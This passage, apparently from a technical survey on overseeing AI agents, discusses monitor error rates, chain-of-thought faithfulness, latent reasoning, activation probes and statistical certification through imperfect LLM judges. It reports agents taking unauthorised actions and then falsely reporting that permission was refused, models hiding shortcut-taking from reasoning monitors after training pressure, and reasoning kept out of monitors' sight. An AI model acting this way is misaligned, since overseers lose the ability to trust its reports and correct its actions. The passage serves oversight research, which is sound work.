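A monitor that reads only final answers would see no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, while one that also reads the reasoning would see none in 12%. Results varied widely by model and also depended on the kind of hint. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, while Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6%. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in any of 819 final answers. Models that followed the professor's hint mentioned it in both the reasoning and the final answer 58.8% of the time, but models that followed their supposed earlier answer usually mentioned that hint only in their reasoning.

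Young detected mentions of the hint by searching for keywords. This method misses paraphrases, and it can also count words unrelated to the hint, since the keyword lists include "source", "pattern" and "consistent" and the reasoning often runs to thousands of words. The 12% may therefore be too low or too high. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

For an overseer, the larger gap is that these figures cover only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so they estimate the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. A model that considers the professor's opinion and rejects it also mentions the professor, so a monitor that flags every mention could flag many harmless runs.

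### Reasoning without words

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in latent states, lists of numbers that they pass from one step to the next without turning them into words. The technique may have moved beyond research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a September 2026 press report that OpenAI's Astra was to use a version called recurrent depth.

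Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured what monitors lose when this happens. They compared versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that reasoned in words, in latent states or not at all. They ran each question with and without a hint that gave the correct answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint only if it changed the model's answer. They trained all the models to rely on hints, because the original models did so to very different degrees, some hardly at all.

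The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for several monitors. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen case of hint-reliance higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each pair, the left figure is for the kind of data the monitor was trained on, and the right figure is for a different dataset of the same general type.

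| Model's reasoning | What the monitor reads | Arithmetic | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| In words | Activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| Latent (CODI) | Latent states translated into words | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
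| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

The kind of task made more difference than whether the model reasoned in words. In arithmetic, a model that relied on the hint often calculated one number and then answered with another. This contradiction appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it didn't. A monitor that flagged only contradictions would therefore miss 21% of the cases of reliance and wrongly flag 4% of the others, so the written reasoning has a δ of at least 0.75. On everyday questions, contradictions appeared in 26% and 7% of cases, respectively, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. There, the same check shows only that δ is at least 0.19.

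Access to activations helped in most cases, but the advantage did not always hold on new data. For SIM-CoT, the monitor's performance fell almost to chance on the new questions. SIM-CoT also comes with a decoder meant to turn each latent state back into a written step, but on everyday questions it produced the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every state. Ferreira and colleagues got these results from a model far smaller than any leading system, which they had trained to rely on hints, and they did not test recurrent depth.

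### Internal states before an action

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studies activations in agents that use simulated tools. The tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact, which decides whether an important action is authorised. In one task, an agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month. Stopping a group of servers would achieve this, but their record shows that another team has reserved them and that nobody may stop them. In the paired version, stopping them is allowed.

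The monitor is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's activations. Fayyazi and colleagues trained it to distinguish violations both from other actions and from the same action when it was authorised, so recognising the type of action was not enough. They then tested it on new runs of four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The table compares its AUROC with that of a classifier trained on the agent's text and of a language model that read the text without special training. (The language model scored only about a third of the cases.)

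| Moment | Readout | Trained text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| At the violation, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| At the violation, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

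"At the violation" means after the agent has written its reasoning and before it writes the command. By then the plan is usually in the text, and a monitor that reads the text does about as well as the readout. The readout's clearest advantage is that it takes microseconds, while the language model took 33 seconds per action.

The readout flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of authorised important actions, at a threshold chosen to flag about 10% of the latter. That corresponds to a δ of at least 0.70. The invented error rates of the monitor in the running example, 20% and 5%, are therefore not far from those researchers have measured under favourable conditions.

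False reports were harder to predict. Some agents acted without permission, then asked for it as if they had not yet acted, and finally reported that they could not act because permission had been refused. Fayyazi and colleagues measured how many of 65 false reports from three of the models each monitor could predict just before the agent wrote its report.

| Monitor | Caught at 10% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
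|---|---|---|
| Combined activation readouts | 60% | 48% |
| Trained text classifier | 55% | 32% |
| Language model reading actions only | 29% | 20% |
| Language model reading reasoning and actions | 11% | 5% |

The bottom row is about what random flagging would achieve, but the trained classifier caught five times as many false reports using the agent's text. In Xu's terms, most of the language model's shortfall was in knowledge or utilisation, so a better monitor could recover at least part of it without any new observations.

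The order of events in a log also helps predict whether an agent's report is false. When agents asked for permission after a violation, 70% of reports were false, compared with 8% when they did not. Part of this difference comes from pooling models, because Muse asked afterwards most often and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely when the agent had asked for permission after the violation.

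### When the agent does not know

Fayyazi and colleagues prove that, on their paired tasks, no monitor can do this well before the agent has seen the deciding fact.

1. Until the fact appears, the agent receives the same instructions and the same tool results in both versions.
2. Its next action depends only on what it has received so far and on chance, so each possible action has the same probability in both versions. Step by step, the whole transcript has the same distribution too.
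3. Activations are calculated from the transcript and the model's fixed weights, so they also have the same distribution.
4. A monitor that reads any of this therefore flags both versions equally often.

This is the case δ = 0, and AUROCs measured before the deciding fact appeared were between 0.48 and 0.51. The lemma does not cover a monitor that looks up the fact elsewhere, for instance in the company's permission records. An overseer can also forbid the agent from taking important actions without first checking their authorisation. The transcript shows a breach of that rule even if it does not show the deciding fact.

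A similar problem arises if the agent has seen false information. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in tool results, agents accepted instructions signed in the user's name as genuine. The readout did not flag these agents because it detects an agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, and they believed they had permission. Fayyazi and colleagues had to recalibrate it with examples of this kind of mistake, from 29 AgentDojo tasks, before it could recognise agents that were following a hidden instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.98.

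They also used the readout to prevent violations. When it flagged an action, they shifted the agent's activations away from violating and had the agent rewrite that turn. For Gemma-4, this reduced violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns anyway. Checking every action reduced the share of runs with a violation from 68% to 15%. An overseer's transition function therefore has to reflect that another attempt is likely after a prevented violation.

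### Training can change the channel

Error rates measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI paper, showed that a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it taking shortcuts in programming tasks. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more of it the agents learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them in their reasoning.

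Google accidentally did something similar when it misapplied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

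A monitor that counted mentions would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Suppose an overseer measured the 11.2% miss rate at the start of training and kept using it, with the running example's 1% prior and 5% false-alarm rate. After a silence, the overseer would put the probability of a shortcut at 0.12%. By the end of training, the correct figure would be 0.39%, more than three times as high.

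Such a change can also go unnoticed because nobody has a test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning text, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

### Observation models an overseer could defend

The measurements can be turned into observation models, and the table shows how each would change a prior of 1%. Where nobody has measured a false-alarm rate, the table assumes it is zero, which gives the lowest belief possible when the monitor raises no alarm.

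| Channel and target | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Belief after silence | Belief after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs, leak in the compared value | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.003% | 53% |
| Two runs, leak elsewhere in the reply | 98.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Final answer, influence of a hint | 67% | not measured | at least 0.67% | unknown |
| Reasoning text, influence of a hint or a shortcut | 11–36% | not measured | at least 0.11–0.37% | unknown |
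| Language model reading the reasoning, false report | 89% | 10% | 0.99% | 1.1% |
| Activations, false report | 40% | 10% | 0.45% | 5.7% |
| Activations, action the agent knows is unauthorised | 2–16% | 7–14% | 0.02–0.19% | 5.7–12% |

A single transcript may justify no change in belief about a property that can be detected only by comparing runs. For the other channels, the overseer should treat the table as a starting point and measure the error rates on its own system, separately for each kind of violation and again after any further training. Until then, a range is easier to defend than a single number, and the cautious choice is the highest risk in that range.

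The range also has to allow for violations that the channel cannot show. Suppose one unauthorised action in ten comes from an agent that wrongly believes it has permission. The activation readout would flag those cases no more often than authorised ones, so with a false-alarm rate of 14% it would miss 86% of them. If it missed 16% of the other unauthorised actions, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 86% = 23%.

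The overseer also cannot multiply the miss rates of two channels as if their errors were independent. In Young's data, 12.2% of reasoning texts and 67.2% of final answers did not mention the hint. If these omissions were independent, they would occur together in 8.2% of cases, but they did so in 11.8%.

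## Certifying a failure rate through an imperfect judge

An overseer deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how often it fails. The overseer can estimate this by running the system on a large set of test cases and counting the failures. People can rarely read every transcript, so a second language model, the "judge", often grades them. A judge is a monitor used for testing, and like any monitor it can miss a real failure or flag a run that was fine.

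### What a clean test shows

Suppose first that the staff notice every failure. The earlier calculation for a failure rate of 0.1% extends to any rate p. If n independent cases contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which the chance of such a result, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

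*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harm, the harm rate is at most 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. As with the two-level statements discussed earlier, that confidence describes the test.

The same formula gives the probability of false certification, the chance that a system with a given failure rate still produces a clean result. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

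| True failure rate | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | Cases needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

Kaur also calculates how far a result should move an overseer's belief. If the two hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, while one failure in 520 prompts multiplies them by 1.54. With the first pair of rates, one failure would favour the lower rate, because about five failures would be expected at 1%.

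How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It then needs evidence that divides those odds by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

All these numbers depend on the cases being independent, but test authors often write many variants of one prompt. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The failure rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled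 per prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

A more discriminating test can replace thousands of prompts. Suppose a team of expert testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by 9. About 4,400 clean prompts would do the same if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. To learn the team's success rate against dangerous models, evaluators have to try the procedure on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

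### When the judge misses failures

Now suppose a judge reads every transcript and people review every one it flags. False alarms take reviewers' time but do not count as failures. If the judge catches a share s of failures, confirmed failures occur at the rate s × p. A test with no confirmed failures therefore puts the earlier bound on s × p, and dividing that bound by s gives the bound on p.

The monitor in the running example has a miss rate of 20%, so s = 0.8. With 520 clean runs, the bound becomes 0.57% ÷ 0.8 = 0.72%. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes 3,744 runs instead of 2,995. The reviewers would have to read roughly 187 false flags in those runs.

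The staff also have to estimate s. Suppose the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. To be 95% confident overall, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two estimates. Then s is at least 70.8% and s × p is at most 0.71%, so p is at most 1.0%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for s. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives an upper bound on a judge's average error on future cases, but when failures are rare, that error is low even for a judge that never raises a flag.

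Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case in which s was close to zero. Their company's agent takes food and drink orders, and an automatic gate passes or fails each test conversation. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch. The rule of three would put the defect rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge had noticed many of the problems, and wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. None of these notes affected the gate, which reacted only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scoring form was also too narrow. It had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart ended up under brand voice. An overseer therefore has to measure s over the whole path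 from the failure to the final count.

### Correcting the raw count

In very large tests, people cannot review every flag either, and the staff have only the judge's flag rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, TPR the share of failures that the judge flags (s above), and FPR its false-alarm rate. Then

flag rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the running example, the monitor flags 5.75% of runs, so the correction gives θ = (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.01, or 1%, which is the correct value. The divisor, 0.75, is also the flag's total-variation distance δ.

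When failures are rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate, because most flags are then false alarms. If the monitor's real false-alarm rate were 4% while the staff believed it was 5%, it would flag 4.76% of runs and the formula would return a failure rate of −0.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates on a film dataset fell below zero, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples. Anyone who publishes a corrected rate should therefore give a confidence interval that covers uncertainty from both the test and the estimates of the judge's error rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

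### The "Noisy but Valid" test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test, designed to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is at or above a limit α. The procedure has five steps.

1. People label a small calibration set, and the judge labels the same cases. The staff estimate TPR from the n₁ failures in the set and FPR from the n₀ clean cases.
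2. They convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger set of n_J cases, which gives the flag rate.
4. The staff calculate a cut-off c = α′ − 1.645σ, where

   σ² = α′(1 − α′) ÷ n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ n₀

5. They certify the model if the flag rate is below c.

The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, 5% of which lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The first term of σ² covers chance variation in the large set, and the other two cover errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR. The weights on those two terms come from the formula α′ = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR, so when α is small, almost all the weight is on FPR.

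Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a false certification is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. They call this finite-sample control, but they give no number for the remainder in the theorem. The remainder comes from the bell-curve approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures or tiny calibration sets.

The experiments mostly concern frequent failures. In simulations with a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the false-certification rate stayed within 5%. Adding a good judge made acceptable models easier to certify than using the 100 human labels alone. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 50% gave no advantage, even though it caught 95% of failures. Tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers gave similar results.

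A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually certified more of the acceptable models. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled cases and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large set and on the labelled set. Both methods did worse than an "oracle" version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates.

In one worked example, a small hate-speech classifier was wrongly certified. It was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. In the calibration set of 25 cases, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors but also 9 of its 17 correct answers, so the estimated false-alarm rate was 52.9%. That put α′ at 67.0% and the cut-off at about 46%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. If the estimated error rates had been right, the judge would have flagged about 72% of cases for a classifier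 that was wrong 41% of the time, so the small sample had badly misstated the judge's errors. Overestimating the false-alarm rate is dangerous because it makes real failures look like false alarms.

### The running monitor under this test

For a limit of α = 1%, the running monitor's converted threshold is 5% + 75% × 1% = 5.75%. The monitor flags 5% of runs even when the model is flawless, so the margin 1.645σ has to fit within the remaining 0.75 percentage points.

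Suppose the large set is so large, and TPR so well known, that only the error in FPR matters. Then σ² = 0.99² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n₀ = 0.0466 ÷ n₀. A flawless model passes half the time when 1.645σ equals the gap:

n₀ = 0.0466 × (1.645 ÷ 0.0075)² ≈ 2,240

For a limit of 0.1%, the gap is ten times smaller, and the requirement grows about a hundredfold:

n₀ = 0.0474 × (1.645 ÷ 0.00075)² ≈ 228,000

The table compares this with simply having people label the model's own output and find no failures.

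| Limit | Converted threshold | Gap for a flawless model | Clean cases people must label to calibrate the judge | Clean cases people must label without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.75 points | about 2,240 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.075% | 0.075 points | about 228,000 | 2,995 |

The comparison makes the judge look more useful than it is, because a flawless model passes only half the time with the judge but always passes without it. If the staff knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, they would need no human labels. The judge would have to read about 2,600 runs for the first limit and 232,000 for the second, which may be feasible for a machine. Most of the human labeling in this test therefore goes toward estimating the judge's false-alarm rate.

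Feng and colleagues give a condition for when the judge is worth using. Given enough data, it beats human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ θ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ (1 − θ)] ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]

For the running monitor, the left side is 0.56. If the limit is 1% and the model fails 0.5% of the time, the right side is about 10. The left side never exceeds 1, so no judge could meet the condition by catching more failures. With a limit of 25%, the monitor meets the condition for models that fail between about 19% and 25% of the time.

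When failures are rare, the overseer should have people review the runs the judge flags. Certifying a limit of 0.1% then takes 3,744 runs and about 187 reviews, plus enough known failures to estimate s. The reviews remove false alarms from the count, so the overseer doesn't have to estimate how common they are.

### Judges whose errors have known limits

Another way to improve the estimate is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate θ, TPR and FPR together by choosing the values that make all the labels most probable. A labelled failure that the judge flags has probability θ × TPR, and one that it misses has probability θ × (1 − TPR). The formulas for clean cases are the same, with 1 − θ in place of θ and FPR in place of TPR. When only the judge has labelled a case, the probability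 that it flags the case is FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ.

They then restrict TPR and FPR to ranges calculated from the human-labelled cases. Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning it contains the true value with probability 75%, given the labels and a uniform prior. More labels narrow the range.

The restriction keeps a small calibration set from producing extreme estimates, but it can introduce a bias. In a simplified version with fixed values for TPR and FPR, Shen and colleagues show that as more data arrives, the bias from a wrong value remains but the benefit of a steadier estimate fades. When failures are rare, a wrong FPR causes most of the bias. At θ = 1%, a one-point error in FPR shifts the estimate 99 times as far as a one-point error in TPR.

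The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. The reduction was up to about 30% for a version of the method that fits separate error rates for cases where the judge is more or less confident. The gains were largest with few human labels.

These results concern how accurate an estimate is, whereas *Noisy but Valid* limits the chance of a wrong certificate. An estimate that is closer to the truth on average can still be too low too often. The 75% ranges are also narrow for a safety claim. If they were independent, both would contain the true value only about 56% of the time.

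An overseer that needs a certificate can use such ranges more cautiously by reporting the highest failure rate they allow. Suppose the monitor flags 5.75% of runs, and the overseer knows only that TPR is between 70% and 90% and FPR is between 4% and 6%. The failure rate is highest when TPR and FPR are both at their lowest, which gives (5.75 − 4) ÷ (70 − 4) = 2.7%, compared with the true rate of 1%.

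### Certifying against a public limit

None of these methods determines what the limit should be. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require risk to be acceptable without quantifying what that means. They propose certification in two stages: a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and the developer then shows by sampling that the system's failure rate is below that limit. Setting the limit first stops a developer from choosing one that its system happens to meet.

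The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the model:

1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly, and make many randomly altered copies, for example images with added glare.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these numbers follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If so, use the curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer crosses a set threshold.
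4. Repeat this for many inputs of one category, average the results, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one.

The bell curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape far from the observed data. When researchers altered single characters in the input of language models, the confidence scores often failed the bell-curve check. When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until it passes, which also narrows what the certificate covers.

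They illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system and the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, but only as a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real system. Doing so with Hoeffding's inequality would be infeasible, because the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to keep the margin below one in a billion with 99% confidence, even if the estimated failure probability were zero for every image. They also compare a limit per hour with a probability per altered image, and they start only from images that the system classifies correctly, so missing a pedestrian in an unaltered image does not count as a failure.

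This approach avoids the imperfect judge because every test image has a known correct category. An overseer of a language-model agent rarely has known correct answers to check against, so it could adopt the first stage but would still need a judge, or people, for the second.

### What has to stay constant

All the calculations assume that the test cases are drawn at random from the situations the certificate covers, and that they are independent or the analyst has allowed for their dependence. Deployment may bring different situations, a problem discussed in a later section. *Bounding the Black Box* also draws the alterations to each input at random, so its certificate does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst alteration.

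The methods that use a judge also assume that its error rates are the same in the calibration set and in the test. These rates can vary a great deal with the material. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one judge's error rate was 2.3% on film recommendations, 7.5% on Yelp data and 21.8% on Amazon products.

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can also depend on which model produced the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models on the same biology questions. TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this difference, so at 0.09 a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected estimate. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, a corrected comparison ranked the better model below the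 worse one with high confidence.

A small change in the judge's false-alarm rate can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the staff measured this rate as 6% on last year's model, but it is 5% on the new one. For a failure limit of 1%, they would set the converted threshold at 6% + 74% × 1% = 6.74%. Even with unlimited data, the test would then certify a new model that fails up to (6.74 − 5) ÷ 75 = 2.3% of the time. The staff therefore need fresh human labels for each new model, so the judge saves much less labeling than intended.

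Finally, the methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers overlook the same well-disguised failures as the judge, those failures enter the calibration set as clean cases, so the estimated miss rate is too low. More labels from the same reviewers would not correct the error.

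## Dividing a risk budget across steps, proposals and monitors

A failure limit usually covers a whole run, but the overseer makes its decisions one step at a time. At each step it may have to judge several proposals and may have several monitors to consult. It needs limits for the steps, proposals and monitors that together keep the run within its risk budget.

### The union bound

Let Vᵢ be the event that a violation occurs at step i of a run with N steps. Then

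Pr(a violation at any step) ≤ Pr(V₁) + Pr(V₂) + … + Pr(V_N)

We can see why by counting over a large number of runs. Each run with a violation adds one to the count on the left side and one for every violating step to the count on the right, so the right side can't be smaller. This inequality, the union bound, holds however the steps are related.

A planner can therefore give each step i a share δᵢ of the budget. If the probability of a violation at step i is at most δᵢ, and the shares add up to at most Δ, then the probability of any violation during the run is at most Δ. With a 1% budget and 20 steps, equal shares are 0.05% each. In the running example, the belief in a violation after silence is 0.21%, so an overseer with equal shares could not let the agent take even one step.

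### Safety margins for hidden quantities

Some hidden facts are quantities rather than modes. For example, an overseer may have only an estimate of how much an agent has spent on cloud services, because the bills arrive late. If the overseer's belief is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the spending limit is g, then

Pr(spending > g) ≤ δ exactly when m ≤ g − z(δ) × σ

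Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a Gaussian quantity exceeds with probability δ. The overseer has to keep its estimate below the real limit by a safety margin of z(δ) standard deviations. The multiple is 2.33 for a risk of 1% and 3.29 for a risk of 0.05%. With a limit of $1,000, the highest acceptable estimates are these:

| Standard deviation of the belief | One check at 1% | 20 checks at 0.05% each |
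|---|---|---|
| $50 | $884 | $835 |
| $100 | $767 | $671 |

Going from one check to 20 reduces the agent's usable budget by roughly $50 when the standard deviation is $50, and by roughly $100 when it is $100. The margin is the product of z(δ) and σ, so adding steps reduces the budget more when observation is poor.

The standard deviation also grows the further ahead a planner looks. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), simulated an object whose position estimate started with a variance of 0.001 and gained another 0.001 at each step. After ten steps the standard deviation was √11, or about 3.3, times its starting value, and the margin for a given risk had grown by the same factor.

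These multiples depend heavily on assuming a bell curve. If the overseer knew only the mean and standard deviation of its belief, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, would require 9.95 standard deviations for a 1% risk and 44.7 for 0.05%. Small shares of the risk budget make the problem worse, because they depend on the tail of the curve, where there is least data.

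### Moving risk to where it is useful

Splitting the risk budget equally is simple but wasteful. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1% over a whole race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corners and a wide one elsewhere.

Ono and Williams turned this idea into an algorithm for finding the cheapest plan within a risk budget:

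1. Give every constraint at every step an equal share of the budget.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin, and find the cheapest plan that respects all the margins.
3. Separate the active constraints, where the plan goes right up to the margin, from the inactive ones, where it leaves room to spare. If all the constraints are active, or none are, stop.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the risk that the plan actually takes there, and lower the share part of the way to that figure. The new share is α × old share + (1 − α) × actual risk, with α between 0 and 1.
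5. Divide the freed risk equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and repeat until the cost hardly changes.

Suppose an agent starts with a 1% risk budget split equally across 20 steps. Fifteen steps stay inside a sandbox and carry an actual risk of 0.001% each, while the five that touch outside systems use their full share. With α = 0.7, one round raises each outside step's share from 0.05% to 0.094%. If the sandbox risks stay the same, further rounds bring that share close to 0.197%, and the multiple in the safety margin falls from 3.29 to 2.88.

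The cost cannot rise from one round to the next, because taking back unused risk leaves the current plan permissible and giving more risk to the active constraints only adds plans to choose from. If the cost function is convex and the risk budget is at most 50%, finding the best allocation is also a convex problem, so any local optimum is global. But the algorithm can still stop too early, for instance when every constraint is active, and Ono and Williams do not prove that it reaches the optimum.

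They compared it with other methods on 237 random problems with a 5% limit:

| Method | Average cost | Probability of failure | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 |
| Subgradient search over allocations | 0.098 | 1.8% | 26.4 |
| Ellipsoidal bound on the whole distribution | 0.350 | under 0.001% | 0.05 |
| Optimisation on random samples | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 |

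The ellipsoidal method was so cautious that its plans had almost four times the cost. The sampling method came close on cost, but with a finite number of samples it does not guarantee that its plans stay within the limit.

Ono and colleagues' later p-Sulu planner extends risk allocation to obstacles and flexible schedules. They tested its core algorithm on 100 problems, each with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit on the probability of failure. The optimised allocation gave an average failure probability of 0.96%, while equal shares gave 0.022%, about 2% of the budget. Optimising the allocation reduced the quantity being minimised by 8%, but computing a plan took 55 seconds instead of 0.4. The sampling method failed 12.4% of the time, far above the limit.

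In simulated flights with a 0.01% limit on the probability of entering no-fly zones, p-Sulu's plans had about a 0.003% probability of entering one. Plans from an earlier version that ignored uncertainty had probabilities of 23–37%, and their costs were only 10–12% lower. A tighter risk budget can also change the route. In a room with an obstacle, the planner took a narrow gap under a 10% limit but a detour with three times the cost under a 1% limit. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost by only another 5%.

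An overseer of a language model has no comparable equations for predicting the model's behavior. It can still move some of the risk budget from steps that need little to steps that need more, if it has a defensible estimate of the risk at each step.

### When the union bound overcounts

The union bound is exact if no run can have violations at more than one step. If the steps are independent, 20 shares of 0.05% give a true risk of 0.995%, just under the bound of 1%. The bound is loosest when a violation at one step means a violation at every step, and the true risk is then the bound divided by N.

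The running example is such a case if the hidden mode persists. Suppose the monitor reads the run once and stays silent, and the agent then takes 20 steps. The belief in a violation is 0.21% at each step, so the union bound on the probability of at least one violation is 4.2%. But the agent is violating at either all 20 steps or none, so that probability is still 0.21%. With a 1% budget, a check that uses the union bound would reject this run, even though it uses only about a fifth of the budget.

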